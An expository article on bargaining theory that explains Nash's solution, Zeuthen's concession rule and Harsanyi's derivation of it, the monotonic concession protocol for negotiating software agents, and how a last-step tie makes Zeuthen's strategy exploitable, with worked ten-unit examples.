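# Zeuthen's concession strategy and Rubinstein's alternating-offers model in bargaining between software agents

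## The bargaining problem and the terms used to analyse it

Zeuthen's concession strategy and Rubinstein's alternating-offers model are two theories of how two parties divide a gain that they can obtain only by agreeing. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen published his rule in 1930, with wage disputes in mind. It determines which side should concede next by comparing what each would lose if the talks failed. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) sets out the alternating-offers model, in which two players take turns proposing a division and what each loses by waiting for the next offer determines how much each gets. Both theories began in economics, and designers of software agents, which are programs that act on behalf of a person or a company, later used them to guide how such programs should negotiate.

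Suppose a buyer's program and a seller's program are negotiating the price of a block of computing time. The block is worth $100 to the buyer and costs the seller $40 to supply, so any price between those amounts leaves both better off than no sale. The price determines how they split the $60 gain. At $45, for example, the buyer gains $55 and the seller gains $5. The bargaining problem is to work out which price between $40 and $100 to expect.

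For a long time economists thought that this question had no definite answer. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) says that economists tended to agree that the outcome depended on a vague "bargaining ability". Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book brought game theory to economists, said it depended on psychological traits that their theory did not describe.

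Utility is a number that expresses how much an agent values an outcome. The disagreement outcome, which the software literature calls the conflict deal, is what each agent gets if they make no deal. Theorists usually set its utility to zero for both agents. An agent's reservation value is the worst price it would accept, which in this example is $40 for the seller and $100 for the buyer. The surplus is the two agents' total gain if they agree, in this case $60. The price affects only how they divide the $60.

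A deal is Pareto efficient if no other deal would be better for one agent without being worse for the other. Every price from $40 to $100 is efficient, since each extra dollar for the seller is a dollar less for the buyer. Efficiency therefore rules out a failure to trade, but it doesn't help choose among these prices.

In *Bilateral Negotiation*, Endriss (2006) defines a protocol as the public rules that determine which moves are legal after a given history of offers, when the negotiation ends, and what the agreement then is. A protocol might have both programs name a price at the same time, or have them take turns. A strategy is an agent's private plan for using those rules, such as "Open at $95 and come down by $5 whenever the buyer moves."

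An outside option is what an agent can get by leaving the talks for the best alternative, such as another seller. It is easy to confuse with the disagreement outcome, which Osborne (2018) argues in *Microeconomic Theory II* should stand, in Nash's theory, for a breakdown that nobody chose. He gives the example of two people negotiating over the proceeds of an invention, who may lose everything if a rival publishes first, whereas a buyer who goes to another shop chooses to leave.

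### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much each of two people should expect to gain from an opportunity to bargain. He assumed that they are highly rational, are equally skilled at bargaining, and fully know each other's tastes. He then represented the situation as a set of points on a graph, where each point gives the two people's utilities from an available agreement. The disagreement outcome is at the origin.

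Nash also assumed that this set is bounded, contains its boundary, and is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it. He justified convexity by allowing lotteries. If two deals are available, the bargainers can agree to choose between them by tossing a coin, and the expected utilities lie on the line between the utilities of the two deals.

Nash did not describe any offers or counter-offers. He listed properties, called axioms, that a reasonable outcome should have:

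- Pareto efficiency: the bargainers do not settle on a deal if another available deal would give both of them more.
- Symmetry: if the set of utility pairs stays the same when the two bargainers swap places, they receive equal utilities.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one bargainer's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals become unavailable and the chosen deal is not among them, the choice stays the same.

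Only one rule satisfies all four. It selects the deal with the largest Nash product, which is the two agents' gains over disagreement multiplied together. If a deal gives the agents utilities u₁ and u₂, and disagreement gives them d₁ and d₂, the Nash product is (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂). The deal that maximises it is the Nash solution.

The proof starts by rescaling the two utilities so that disagreement is (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product is (1, 1), which scale invariance permits. No available point can then lie above the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If one did, convexity would make every point between it and (1, 1) available too, and those close enough to (1, 1) would have a product greater than 1. The whole set therefore fits inside a large square that has one side on that line and is symmetric between the two bargainers. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry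 would force the choice of (1, 1). The original set is part of the square and contains (1, 1), so independence of irrelevant alternatives keeps (1, 1) as the choice.

If each program values money dollar for dollar, the product of the two programs' gains from trading the computing time at price p is (p − 40) × (100 − p). It reaches its maximum of 900 at $70, where each side gains $30. A price of $85 gives 45 × 15, or 675.

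The rule also works when there is no money to divide. Nash illustrates this with a barter between Bill and Jack, who together own nine goods. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife, which raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5. Nash worked out the theory as an undergraduate, for an elective course in international economics. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, treat the choice of goods as evidence that a teenager wrote the paper.

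Theorists have disputed the independence axiom more than most. If the deals most favourable to Jack disappear but the Nash solution remains available, Jack's position seems weaker, yet the axiom keeps the outcome the same. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, traces to this controversy a rival rule that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published in 1975, which takes account of the most each bargainer could hope to get. Dropping the symmetry axiom has a milder effect, leaving a family of weighted Nash products in which an exponent on each agent's gain represents its bargaining power.

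### Dividing ten units

The two programs in the price example value money in the same way, so an equal division is expected. A more informative example has agents with different utility functions. Agents A and B have 10 units to divide in whole numbers, and each must receive at least one. If A gets x units, its utility is x and B's is √(10 − x). If they fail to agree, both get zero utility.

The square root means that each further unit adds less to B's utility than the one before. It also makes B averse to risk. A fair coin toss between 1 unit and 9 units gives B an expected utility of (1 + 3)/2 = 2, which is what B would get from 4 units for certain. A would need 5 units for certain to be as well off as with the same toss.

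| A's units | B's units | A's utility | B's utility | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 7.94 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 9.80 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 11.18 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 2.00 | 12.00 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 1.73 | 12.12 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 11.31 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 9.00 |

All nine splits are Pareto efficient. The split that gives A 7 units and B 3 has the largest product. B gets two units fewer than in an equal split because it is risk-averse. Kıbrıs notes that this is a general feature of the Nash solution, in which an agent does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

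Adding the utilities instead of multiplying them would make the chosen split depend on the scale of each utility function, which is arbitrary. Here the sum is largest when A gets 9 units, at 9 + 1 = 10. If B's utilities were all ten times as large, B's preferences would be the same, but the sum would be largest when A gets 1 unit. The products would all be ten times as large too, so the product would still be largest when A gets 7 units.

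Nine separate points do not form a convex set, so Nash's proof does not strictly cover this example. Two changes would restore convexity, and each moves the answer slightly. If the units are perfectly divisible, A receives two thirds of the total, about 6.67 units. Kıbrıs gets the same result for a tariff negotiation with the same utility functions. If the units stay whole but the agents may use lotteries, the best agreement gives A 7 units with a probability of about 0.73 and 6 units otherwise. Its product is 12.14, slightly above the 12.12 for giving A 7 units for certain. Software agents often choose from a finite list of deals without lotteries, and the usual practice is then to find the listed deal with the largest product.

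### Equilibrium and empty threats

The Nash solution does not depend on a protocol, so theorists look for an equilibrium to find out what agents would do under a particular protocol. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither agent gains by deviating alone. In bargaining, this condition is often too weak to determine the outcome.

Suppose A and B divide the same 10 units through a single proposal. A proposes a split, B accepts or rejects it, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. If B's strategy is to reject any proposal that gives it fewer than 6 units, and A's strategy is to propose 4 for itself and 6 for B, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A would get nothing by demanding more, and B has no reason to refuse the 6 units. Similar strategies support every other split that gives A between 1 and 9 units.

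However, B's plan contains a threat that B would not want to carry out. If A proposed to keep 7 units, B would have to choose between 3 units and nothing, and would take the 3. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because it is a pair of strategies that remain best replies to each other after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would never produce. After any proposal, B's best reply is to accept, because even one unit is better than none. A can work this out in advance, so in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium A proposes to keep 9 units and B accepts.

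Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Modeling Bargaining*, prove the corresponding result that the proposer takes everything when the pie can be divided as finely as the players like. If the proposer left the other player any positive share, it could offer half of that share and the other player would still accept. They add that most people do not behave this way. Experimental outcomes cluster around equal and two-to-one splits, which they attribute to a flaw in the assumption about payoffs, since real people care about fairness and resent an insulting offer.

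If B could make a binding commitment before A spoke, its demand for 6 units would be a credible threat. Binmore and colleagues follow the economist Thomas Schelling in doubting that bargainers can often make such commitments, so they rely on subgame perfection.

A's share depends heavily on the protocol. A gets 9 units if it makes the single offer and 1 unit if B does, while the Nash solution gives it 7. Nash proposed a way to connect the two kinds of theory, and game theorists now call this approach the Nash program. As Kuhn and colleagues describe it, the theorist models the negotiation as a game whose moves are the steps of the talks, then checks what each player gets in equilibrium.

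### Complete and private information

So far each agent has had complete information, meaning that it knows the other's utility function and reservation value and, where they matter, its delay cost and deadline. Information is private when an agent knows some of these facts about itself and its opponent does not. The agent's possible types are then the different versions of it that the opponent could be facing, each with a particular valuation, delay cost or deadline.

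Private information can prevent deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose the seller from the earlier example, with a cost of $40, now makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, knowing only that the block is worth either $100 or $60 to the buyer, with equal probability. Both types of buyer would accept a price of $60, which earns the seller $20. Only the type with the higher valuation would accept $100, so that price earns the seller $60 half of the time, or $30 on average. A seller that maximises its expected gain therefore asks for $100. Half of the time there is no sale, even though any price between $40 and $60 would have left both better off.

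Complete information is a strong assumption for software. Endriss points out that a program needs to know its opponent's utility function even to recognise which new proposals count as concessions, and that designers of systems with several independent agents cannot always assume that it does.

### History

Zeuthen's rule appeared in his 1930 book *Problems of Monopoly and Economic Warfare*, twenty years before Nash's paper and without the modern theory of utility. Harsanyi (1956) connected Zeuthen's theory to Nash's in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*. According to Bishop's (1964) summary in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, Harsanyi translated Zeuthen's theory into utility terms and showed that it leads to the same settlement as Nash's, the one with the largest product of gains. The study of alternating offers started with Ingolf Ståhl, who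 from 1967 analysed versions with a fixed end by reasoning backwards from the last round. In 1982 Rubinstein removed the fixed end and showed that, under suitable assumptions about impatience, the game still has a single subgame-perfect equilibrium. Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994) brought the concession strategy to software agents in *Rules of Encounter*, a book about designing conventions for negotiation among computers. They coined the names "Zeuthen strategy" and "monotonic concession protocol". Under the protocol, both agents make proposals at the same time in each round, and each may only repeat its last offer or improve it for the other side.

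## Zeuthen's rule for who concedes next

Zeuthen developed his rule for wage disputes between a union and an employer. Sapsford (2012), in *The Theory of Bargaining*, traces the older view that such disputes have no definite outcome to Francis Edgeworth. Edgeworth argued in 1881 that two traders without competitors would settle somewhere between the worst terms each would accept, and that theory could not narrow the range further. Sapsford credits Zeuthen with the first theory that picks out a single outcome, and dates it to 1928. The University of Copenhagen's list of his publications, *Frederik Zeuthen*, includes a 1929 German article on "undetermined" wage problems, published a year before the English book.

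Zeuthen first assumed that the employer needs the same amount of labour whatever the wage, so that a bargain over the wage rate is also a bargain over the total wage bill. He later dropped this assumption. In his account, each side at every stage of the talks compares accepting the other side's latest offer with holding out for its own demand and risking a strike or lockout.

Suppose the union demands a raise of $5 an hour and the employer offers $2. The employer can afford at most $6, and both sides care only about the money. If the union holds out, it gets $5 if the employer gives in and nothing if the talks fail, so holding out is better than accepting $2 as long as the probability of failure is below 60 percent. The employer keeps $4 of its $6 limit if the union accepts the offer, but only $1 if it grants the union's demand, so it does better by holding out as long as the probability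 of failure is below 75 percent. Under Zeuthen's rule, the side that can tolerate less risk makes the next concession, so the union concedes.

Zeuthen calculated in money. His calculations are the special case of Harsanyi's utility version in which each additional dollar is worth as much to a bargainer as the one before.

### The monotonic concession protocol

Zeuthen's rule determines who should concede, but programs also need to know which moves are legal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, proposed a set of rules for two delivery agents that can exchange letters so that each has less far to walk. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, describes the two-agent protocol that grew out of this work, which by then was a textbook example. It assumes a finite list of possible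 deals, one of which is the conflict deal, and works as follows:

1. In the opening round, both agents propose a deal at the same time. Each may choose any deal on the list.
2. In every later round, both again propose at the same time. Each either repeats its last proposal or makes a concession, which is a new proposal that the other agent strictly prefers to the old one.
3. The agents have an agreement as soon as one of them proposes a deal that the other values at least as highly as its own current proposal. If this is true of both proposals, a coin toss decides between them.
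4. If both agents repeat their last proposals in the same round, the talks end in conflict and both get zero utility.

The agents reach agreement as soon as one offers the other at least what it is asking for, without a separate message of acceptance. If A is asking for 7 of the ten units and B offers A 7 or more, the talks end. The coin toss settles cases in which both agents concede at once and their proposals cross. Suppose A has been asking for 8 units and B has been offering 6. If A lowers its demand to 6 in the same round as B raises its offer to 8, each is offering the other more than the other asks for, and the coin decides whether A gets 6 or 8.

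Zlotkin and Rosenschein's original version differs in two details. When proposals cross in this way, the agents adopt the one with the higher Nash product, and toss a coin only if the products are equal. A would therefore get 6 units, because that deal has a product of 12.00 and the other has 11.31. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also define a concession as a proposal that is worse for the agent making it, and allow only Pareto efficient proposals. Among efficient deals the two definitions are equivalent, because a deal that is worse for one agent must be better for the other. Endriss's definition is more practical because an agent needs only its own utility function to check whether its opponent has conceded.

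The talks must end because the list of deals is finite. Every concession offers the other agent a deal it strictly prefers to the last one, so an agent can never return to an earlier proposal and eventually runs out of concessions. Every round after the first contains at least one concession or ends the talks. In the ten-unit example, the opening proposals are at most eight units apart and each concession closes the gap by at least one unit, so the agents finish within nine rounds.

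This argument would fail if the agents could divide the units as finely as they liked, because an agent could concede half a unit, then a quarter, then an eighth, and go on for ever without giving up a whole unit. According to Sapsford, Harsanyi answered that the smallest unit of money and psychological limits on what people treat as a difference set a minimum size for concessions. Endriss adds that a program may get stuck while working out its next move, which no property of the protocol can prevent. Designers can set a time limit, after which silence counts as a refusal to concede.

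The definition of a concession also depends on there being only one opponent. With three or more agents, a new proposal may be better for one opponent and worse for another. Endriss compares seven possible definitions of a concession to a group and finds that six still guarantee that the talks end. The exception is the weakest, under which a proposal only has to be better for one opponent. An agent could then alternate forever between two proposals that please different opponents.

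The protocol is less central to current research than its place in textbooks might suggest. In *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*, Mohammad identifies two main lines of recent work: strategies for turn-taking protocols and mechanisms that rely on a trusted third party.

### Willingness to risk conflict

Under the protocol, each agent has to decide when to concede and by how much. An agent that concedes too readily gets a worse deal than it could have had, and one that concedes too rarely may end up with the conflict deal. Zeuthen's rule answers both questions by means of a ratio that measures an agent's willingness to risk conflict. If agent i has proposed xᵢ and its opponent has proposed xⱼ, the ratio is:

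Zᵢ = (uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(xⱼ)) / uᵢ(xᵢ)

The numerator is what agent i loses if it accepts its opponent's proposal instead of its own. The denominator is what it loses if there is no deal, given that the conflict deal has zero utility. If agent i's own proposal is worth nothing to it, the ratio is 1 by convention.

The ratio Zᵢ is also the highest probability of conflict at which holding out is still as good for agent i as accepting the opponent's offer. Suppose that holding out leads to conflict with probability p, and that the opponent otherwise accepts xᵢ. Agent i's expected utility is then (1 − p) × uᵢ(xᵢ) from holding out and uᵢ(xⱼ) from accepting, and these are equal when p = Zᵢ. The 60 and 75 percent in the wage dispute are the union's and the employer's ratios.

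A ratio close to 1 means that the opponent's proposal is worth very little to the agent compared with its own, so the agent has little to lose from a conflict. A ratio of zero or less means that the opponent's proposal is at least as good for the agent as its own, so the talks have already ended in agreement. Doubling all of an agent's utilities leaves its ratio unchanged, so the agents can compare ratios without a common utility scale.

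An agent that follows the Zeuthen strategy opens with the deal it likes best. It then concedes whenever its ratio is no higher than its opponent's, and it concedes by the smallest amount that will oblige its opponent to concede next. In the wage dispute, the union would lower its demand to just under $4. At $3.90, the union's ratio is 0.49 and the employer's is 0.48, so the employer must concede next.

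When the ratios are equal, both agents concede, because Zeuthen thought a conflict would be worse for each of them. But if the tie occurs one step from agreement, an agent can gain by not conceding, which makes the strategy exploitable.

### The strategy applied to the ten units

In the ten-unit example, A's utility is the number of units A gets, and B's utility is the square root of the number of units B gets. A's favourite deal gives A 9 units, and B's favourite gives A 1 unit. The table lists each proposal as the number of units A gets.

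| Round | A's proposal | B's proposal | A's ratio | B's ratio | Nash product of A's proposal | Nash product of B's proposal | Who concedes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.889 | 0.667 | 9.00 | 3.00 | B |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 0.556 | 0.592 | 9.00 | 9.80 | A |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.423 | 11.31 | 9.80 | B |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 0.250 | 0.293 | 11.31 | 12.00 | A |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 0.143 | 0.134 | 12.12 | 12.00 | B |
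| 6 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 12.12 | 12.12 | Agreement |

In round 1, A's utility would fall from 9 to 1 if it accepted B's proposal, so its ratio is 8/9. If B accepted A's proposal, it would get one unit instead of nine and its utility would fall from 3 to 1, a ratio of 2/3. B has to concede because its ratio is lower.

B looks for the smallest concession that will make A concede next. Offering A 2 or 3 units would leave B with the lower ratio, so B would have to concede again in the next round. An offer of 4 units is enough. A then lowers its demand by one unit, to 8, and B must concede again. An offer of 5 units would fall just short of making A concede next, so B offers 6. A lowers its demand to 7, which leaves B's ratio slightly lower than A's. B then proposes 7 as well, since any larger offer would give A more than it asks for, and the talks end.

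B gives up six units and A gives up two because B has diminishing returns. In the opening round, each agent offers the other one unit. To B, that unit is worth a third of what it demands, and to A only a ninth, so B has more to lose from a conflict in proportion to what it hopes to gain. If B valued every unit equally, as A does, the opening ratios would be the same, both agents would concede one unit in each round, and they would meet at five units each.

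### Why the final deal has the largest Nash product

In each of the first five rounds, the agent with the lower ratio is also the one whose proposal has the lower Nash product. This is true of any two proposals, as long as each agent's own proposal has positive utility for it. Subtracting each ratio from 1 gives:

1 − Z₁ = u₁(x₂) / u₁(x₁)

1 − Z₂ = u₂(x₁) / u₂(x₂)

Agent 1 has the lower ratio exactly when the first of these fractions is the larger:

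u₁(x₂) / u₁(x₁) > u₂(x₁) / u₂(x₂)

Multiplying both sides by u₁(x₁) × u₂(x₂), which is positive, gives:

u₁(x₂) × u₂(x₂) > u₁(x₁) × u₂(x₁)

The left side is the Nash product of agent 2's proposal, and the right side is the Nash product of agent 1's. So agent 1 has the lower ratio exactly when its proposal has the lower product.

Suppose that only one deal, x*, has the largest product. The agents then end up at x*. Since each agent opens with its favourite deal, the two proposals start on opposite sides of x*, or at x* itself. An agent that has to concede moves to the nearest deal with a higher product than its opponent's proposal. If the opponent has not yet proposed x*, then x* is such a deal, so the conceding agent stops at x* or before it. If the opponent has already proposed x*, no deal has a higher product, and the conceding agent can only finish by proposing x* too. An agent at x* never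 has the lower product, so it never has to move again. The proposals therefore cannot meet anywhere else, and they do meet because the list is finite.

The final deal is also Pareto efficient, provided it gives both agents positive utility. If another deal were better for one agent and no worse for the other, the product of the agents' utilities would be larger under that deal.

When the units are perfectly divisible, the frontier of possible utilities has an elasticity of −1 at the solution, so a small percentage gain in one agent's utility reduces the other's by the same percentage. At that point A has 6.67 units and B has 3.33, so giving A 1 percent more takes 2 percent of B's units. Because B's utility is the square root of its units, it falls by only 1 percent. At an equal split, giving A 1 percent more would take 1 percent of B's units but reduce B's utility by only half a percent,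 so B would concede.

The argument assumes that agents can consider every possible deal. Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, point out that agents with only local information may get stuck at a deal whose product is higher than its neighbours' but lower than that of some deal further away. This cannot happen if both utility functions are concave, as they are in the ten-unit example, because the product then has a single peak. Sapsford discusses harder cases in which the set of possible utilities curves inwards so sharply that each concession lowers the product. If the agents can agree on lotteries between deals, however, the set also includes the straight lines between those deals, so it no longer curves inwards and the problem disappears.

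### Harsanyi's derivation

The proof shows where the strategy leads, but it gives no reason why the agent with the lower ratio should be the one to concede. Zeuthen's reason was largely intuitive. In 1956 Harsanyi derived the rule from more general postulates about rational bargainers. Sapsford counts five of them, while Endriss presents the derivation with four:

- Symmetry: the two agents follow identical strategies.
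- Perfect information: each agent correctly estimates the probability that the other will definitely reject a given proposal.
- Monotonicity: an agent's probability of refusing to concede never falls when the utility it would lose by accepting the other's proposal rises.
- Expected-utility maximisation: an agent concedes if and only if conceding gives it a higher expected utility than refusing.

Suppose the agents have a single round in which each accepts or rejects the other's proposal. Let p₁ be the probability that agent 1 rejects x₂, and p₂ the probability that agent 2 rejects x₁. If agent 1 rejects x₂, it gets its own proposal when agent 2 gives in and nothing otherwise, so it expects (1 − p₂) × u₁(x₁). If it accepts, it gets u₁(x₂). Accepting is better when:

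u₁(x₂) > (1 − p₂) × u₁(x₁)

Rearranging this gives Z₁ < p₂. Agent 1 should therefore accept for certain if its ratio Z₁ is below p₂, the probability that agent 2 will refuse, and refuse for certain if Z₁ is above p₂. The same reasoning applies to agent 2, with Z₂ and p₁.

When the ratios lie between 0 and 1, both conditions hold only if one agent accepts while the other refuses, or if both gamble. The agents cannot both be certain to refuse, because each would then face certain conflict and prefer to accept, nor can they both be certain to accept, because each could then refuse at no risk and get its own proposal. If both gamble, p₁ equals Z₂ and p₂ equals Z₁, which makes each agent indifferent between accepting and refusing.

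Symmetry means that the same function must give both agents' probabilities of refusing, with the agent's own ratio and its opponent's as inputs. When the ratios are equal, the probabilities must be equal too, so only the gamble is consistent and each agent refuses with a probability below 1. When the ratios are unequal, monotonicity rules out the agent with the lower ratio always refusing. If it did, its probability of refusing would fall below 1 when the utility it would lose by accepting rose enough to make the ratios equal. Under Zeuthen's rule, the agent with the lower ratio concedes and the other refuses, which satisfies monotonicity.

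The gamble is harder to exclude. In the opening round of the ten-unit example, A would refuse with a probability of 0.67 and B with a probability of 0.89. B would be more likely to refuse although it has more to lose, and the talks would fail 59 percent of the time. Endriss's version of the monotonicity postulate, taken literally, permits the gamble, although he presents monotonicity as leaving Zeuthen's rule almost the only possibility. Each agent's probability of refusing would depend only on its opponent's ratio, so it would never fall as the agent's own loss rose. A further condition would exclude the gamble, such as a requirement that the agent with the lower ratio is never more likely to refuse than the other.

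Even then, the derivation does not cover equal ratios. Endriss notes that showing that both agents concede in that case requires a variant of expected-utility maximisation that allows for simultaneous concessions.

Endriss also questions the comparison of expected utilities. Harsanyi assumes that agent 1 gets x₂ whenever it accepts x₂, but agent 2 may accept x₁ at the same moment. The agents would then have to choose between the two proposals at random. Allowing for this, agent 1's expected utility from accepting is:

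p₂ × u₁(x₂) + (1 − p₂) × ½ × (u₁(x₁) + u₁(x₂))

Accepting is now more attractive, since it sometimes brings agent 1 its own proposal. The highest risk that agent 1 will tolerate falls from Z₁ to:

(u₁(x₁) − u₁(x₂)) / (u₁(x₁) + u₁(x₂))

This equals Z₁ / (2 − Z₁), which rises with Z₁. The agent with the lower ratio therefore still has the lower limit, and Endriss finds that the rule for who concedes does not change. In the opening round of the ten-unit example, A's limit falls from 0.89 to 0.80 and B's from 0.67 to 0.50, so B still concedes.

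### Objections

Economists have disputed the symmetry postulate in particular. Schelling (1958) argues in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games* that symmetry does not follow from rationality. He imagines two players who can share $100 as soon as they agree how to divide it. Both confidently expect the first to get $80 and the second $20, and each knows the other expects this. Neither has made a mistake that an observer could identify. If the second player had insisted on $50, confident that both expected an equal split, both would have been mistaken, and an observer could not tell which of them was irrational or whether both were. Schelling accepts that symmetry may help players settle on the same outcome, but only as one influence among many.

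He also objects to assuming that both players always have the same moves. Suppose the room has a turnstile that lets players out but not back in, and a player's last offer stands after it leaves. A player that makes an offer favouring itself and leaves first forces the other to accept that offer or get nothing. These objections are strongest when the theory is used to predict what people will do. Someone who designs both programs can give them the same strategy and the same moves, but rival companies don't have that control over each other's programs.

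Another objection is that an agent calculating its ratio assumes its opponent will either give in completely or break off the talks, but neither happens when both follow the strategy. In the ten-unit example, A calculates in round 1 as if B might let it have 9 units, gets an offer of 4 instead, and then calculates the same way again. Sapsford reports the economist Edward Saraydar's complaint that such bargainers cannot learn from earlier rounds.

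Sapsford adds that neither Zeuthen nor Harsanyi explains how a bargainer estimates the risk of conflict. An agent can apply the rule without this estimate, because the ratio depends only on utilities. The gap affects the justification for the rule, which relies on each agent comparing its ratio with the actual risk. Jan Pen tried to fill this gap in the 1950s by making each side's estimate depend on how much the other would lose from a conflict. He got two equations for a single unknown, the wage, and did not explain how bargaining would make them consistent.

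The Zeuthen-Harsanyi theory also assumes that both bargainers perceive the losses from disagreement identically. Crawford (1980), in *A Note on the Zeuthen-Harsanyi Theory of Bargaining*, finds that the theory's conclusions can be extremely sensitive to small departures from this assumption, depending on whether the bargainers' prior beliefs about those losses are optimistic.

Zeuthen's process leaves no room for strikes, which is perhaps its most awkward consequence as a theory of wage disputes. Sapsford observes that if the two sides can agree on lotteries, the process always reaches a settlement when one exists that would be better for both than a conflict. The wage is determined by the threat of a strike that is never carried out.

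### Strike length and unequal solutions

John Hicks published another theory of wage bargaining in 1932, based on how long a strike would last. For each expected length, he considered the highest wage the employer would pay to avoid the strike and the lowest wage the union would accept instead of striking. As the expected length increases, the union's wage falls and the employer's rises, up to the point at which the employer would rather close down. Hicks argued that the wage at which the two are equal is the highest a skilful union negotiator can obtain. He attributed most actual strikes to faulty negotiation, in which the two sides disagree about how long the workers will hold out.

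Bishop combined the two theories in 1964. He kept Zeuthen's procedure but replaced the highest tolerable risk with the longest strike each side would endure to get its full demand. The side with the shorter limit concedes.

The two measures are closely related. Suppose A and B are negotiating a 90-day contract, the utilities in the ten-unit example are daily payoffs, and neither agent discounts later payoffs. If A accepts B's opening offer, it gets 1 a day for 90 days. If it holds out for its own demand and wins after 80 days, it gets 9 a day for the remaining 10 days, which is the same total, so A's limit is 80 days. B's limit is 60 days, because 3 a day for the remaining 30 days equals 1 a day for 90. As fractions of the contract, these limits are 8/9 and 2/3, the same as the ratios in the first row of the table.

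The answers can differ when the agents discount the future. In Sapsford's account of Bishop's model, the contract runs for ever and agent i discounts payoffs at a continuous rate rᵢ, so that winning after a strike of length s is worth e^(−rᵢs) times as much as winning at once. The longest strike it will endure is then:

sᵢ = (ln uᵢ(xᵢ) − ln uᵢ(xⱼ)) / rᵢ

Repeating the proof with these limits instead of Zeuthen's ratios shows that the final deal maximises u₁^(1/r₁) × u₂^(1/r₂), a weighted Nash product. If both agents have the same discount rate, the weights are equal and the deal is the ordinary Nash solution. Otherwise the more patient agent has the larger exponent and does better than it would with equal rates. In the ten-unit example, if B's discount rate is twice A's, A gets 8 units instead of 7. If A's rate is twice B's, A gets 5, because its impatience cancels the advantage it had from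 B's diminishing returns.

Dias and Vetschera also arrive at a weighted product, but for a different reason. They address two oddities in the standard model. Each agent considers that its opponent might quit but never considers quitting itself, and each expects a partial concession to bring either immediate surrender or a breakdown. In their version, an agent quits only if a better outside option turns up. The agents also expect that the talks may continue and end in a compromise, and each has a confidence level γ, between 0 and 1, that determines where it expects them to end.

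If talks continue, agent i expects a utility of γᵢ × uᵢ(xᵢ) + (1 − γᵢ) × uᵢ(xⱼ). An agent with a confidence of γᵢ = 1 expects its own proposal in full, as in Zeuthen's theory. An agent with a confidence near zero expects little more than the offer it already has, so it will accept almost no risk to continue.

Dias and Vetschera show that if both utility functions are concave, the agents reach the deal that maximises u₁^γ₁ × u₂^γ₂. Only the ratio of the agents' confidence levels, γ₁ and γ₂, matters, so two equally timid agents reach the same Nash solution as two equally bold ones. If A is twice as confident as B in the ten-unit example, A gets 8 units, the same as when B is twice as impatient as A.

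Dias and Vetschera tested the model on utility functions that did not have to be concave. They simulated talks for 100,000 random pairs of functions, then for another 100,000 to check that the results were stable. Equally confident agents always reached the Nash solution. When one agent's confidence was 0.95 and the other's 0.05, between 37 and 38 percent of the talks missed the deal with the largest weighted product. A seller with low confidence got on average only 49 percent of what the Nash solution would have given it, while a seller with high confidence got about a third more than in the Nash solution. The two agents' combined utility was still 90 percent of the highest possible total.

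In this model, confidence benefits an agent whether or not it is justified. The two agents' expectations may conflict, and always do when both are fully confident. In the ten-unit example, each agent starts by expecting 9 units.

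## How Zeuthen's rule can be exploited

A company must assume that its rivals may find out how its program negotiates. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore look for a stable strategy, meaning one that puts two agents in a Nash equilibrium when both use it. Even if everyone knows that one agent uses such a strategy, the other agent's designer gains nothing by choosing a different one.

Zeuthen's strategy almost meets this standard. If the agent with the lower ratio refuses to concede, its opponent also refuses, so the talks end in conflict and both get nothing. But when the ratios are equal, the strategy requires both agents to concede, so one agent can refuse and rely on the other's concession to continue the talks. Endriss notes that this matters only if the tie comes immediately before an agreement.

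### The last-step tie

Suppose A and B are dividing 9 indivisible units and each values every unit equally. After a few rounds, each is asking for 5 units and offering the other 4. Each would lose one unit out of five by accepting the other's offer, so both ratios are 1/5 and both agents should concede. Each then offers the other 5 units, and a coin toss decides who gets them, so each agent gets 4.5 units on average.

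A single concession would have been enough, however. If A repeats its demand while B concedes, A gets 5 units for certain.

| | B concedes | B holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **A concedes** | 4.5 each on average | A gets 4, B gets 5 |
| **A holds out** | A gets 5, B gets 4 | Both get 0 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken. Each side does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way.

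Zlotkin and Rosenschein's remedy is the extended Zeuthen strategy. An agent follows Zeuthen's rule until it reaches a last-step tie, and then decides at random whether to concede. To find the right probability, let q be the probability that B holds out. A's expected utility is:

- 4q + 4.5(1 − q) if A concedes
- 5(1 − q) if A holds out

These are equal when q = 1/9. If B holds out less often than that, A does better by always holding out, and if B holds out more often, A does better by always conceding. The same is true with the roles reversed, so the two agents are in equilibrium when each holds out with probability 1/9.

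The extended strategy is stable, unlike the original, because neither agent can gain by deviating from it. But it is no longer fully efficient. Both agents hold out at the same time once in every 81 negotiations on average, and then they get nothing, which lowers each agent's expected utility from 4.5 to 40/9, or about 4.44.

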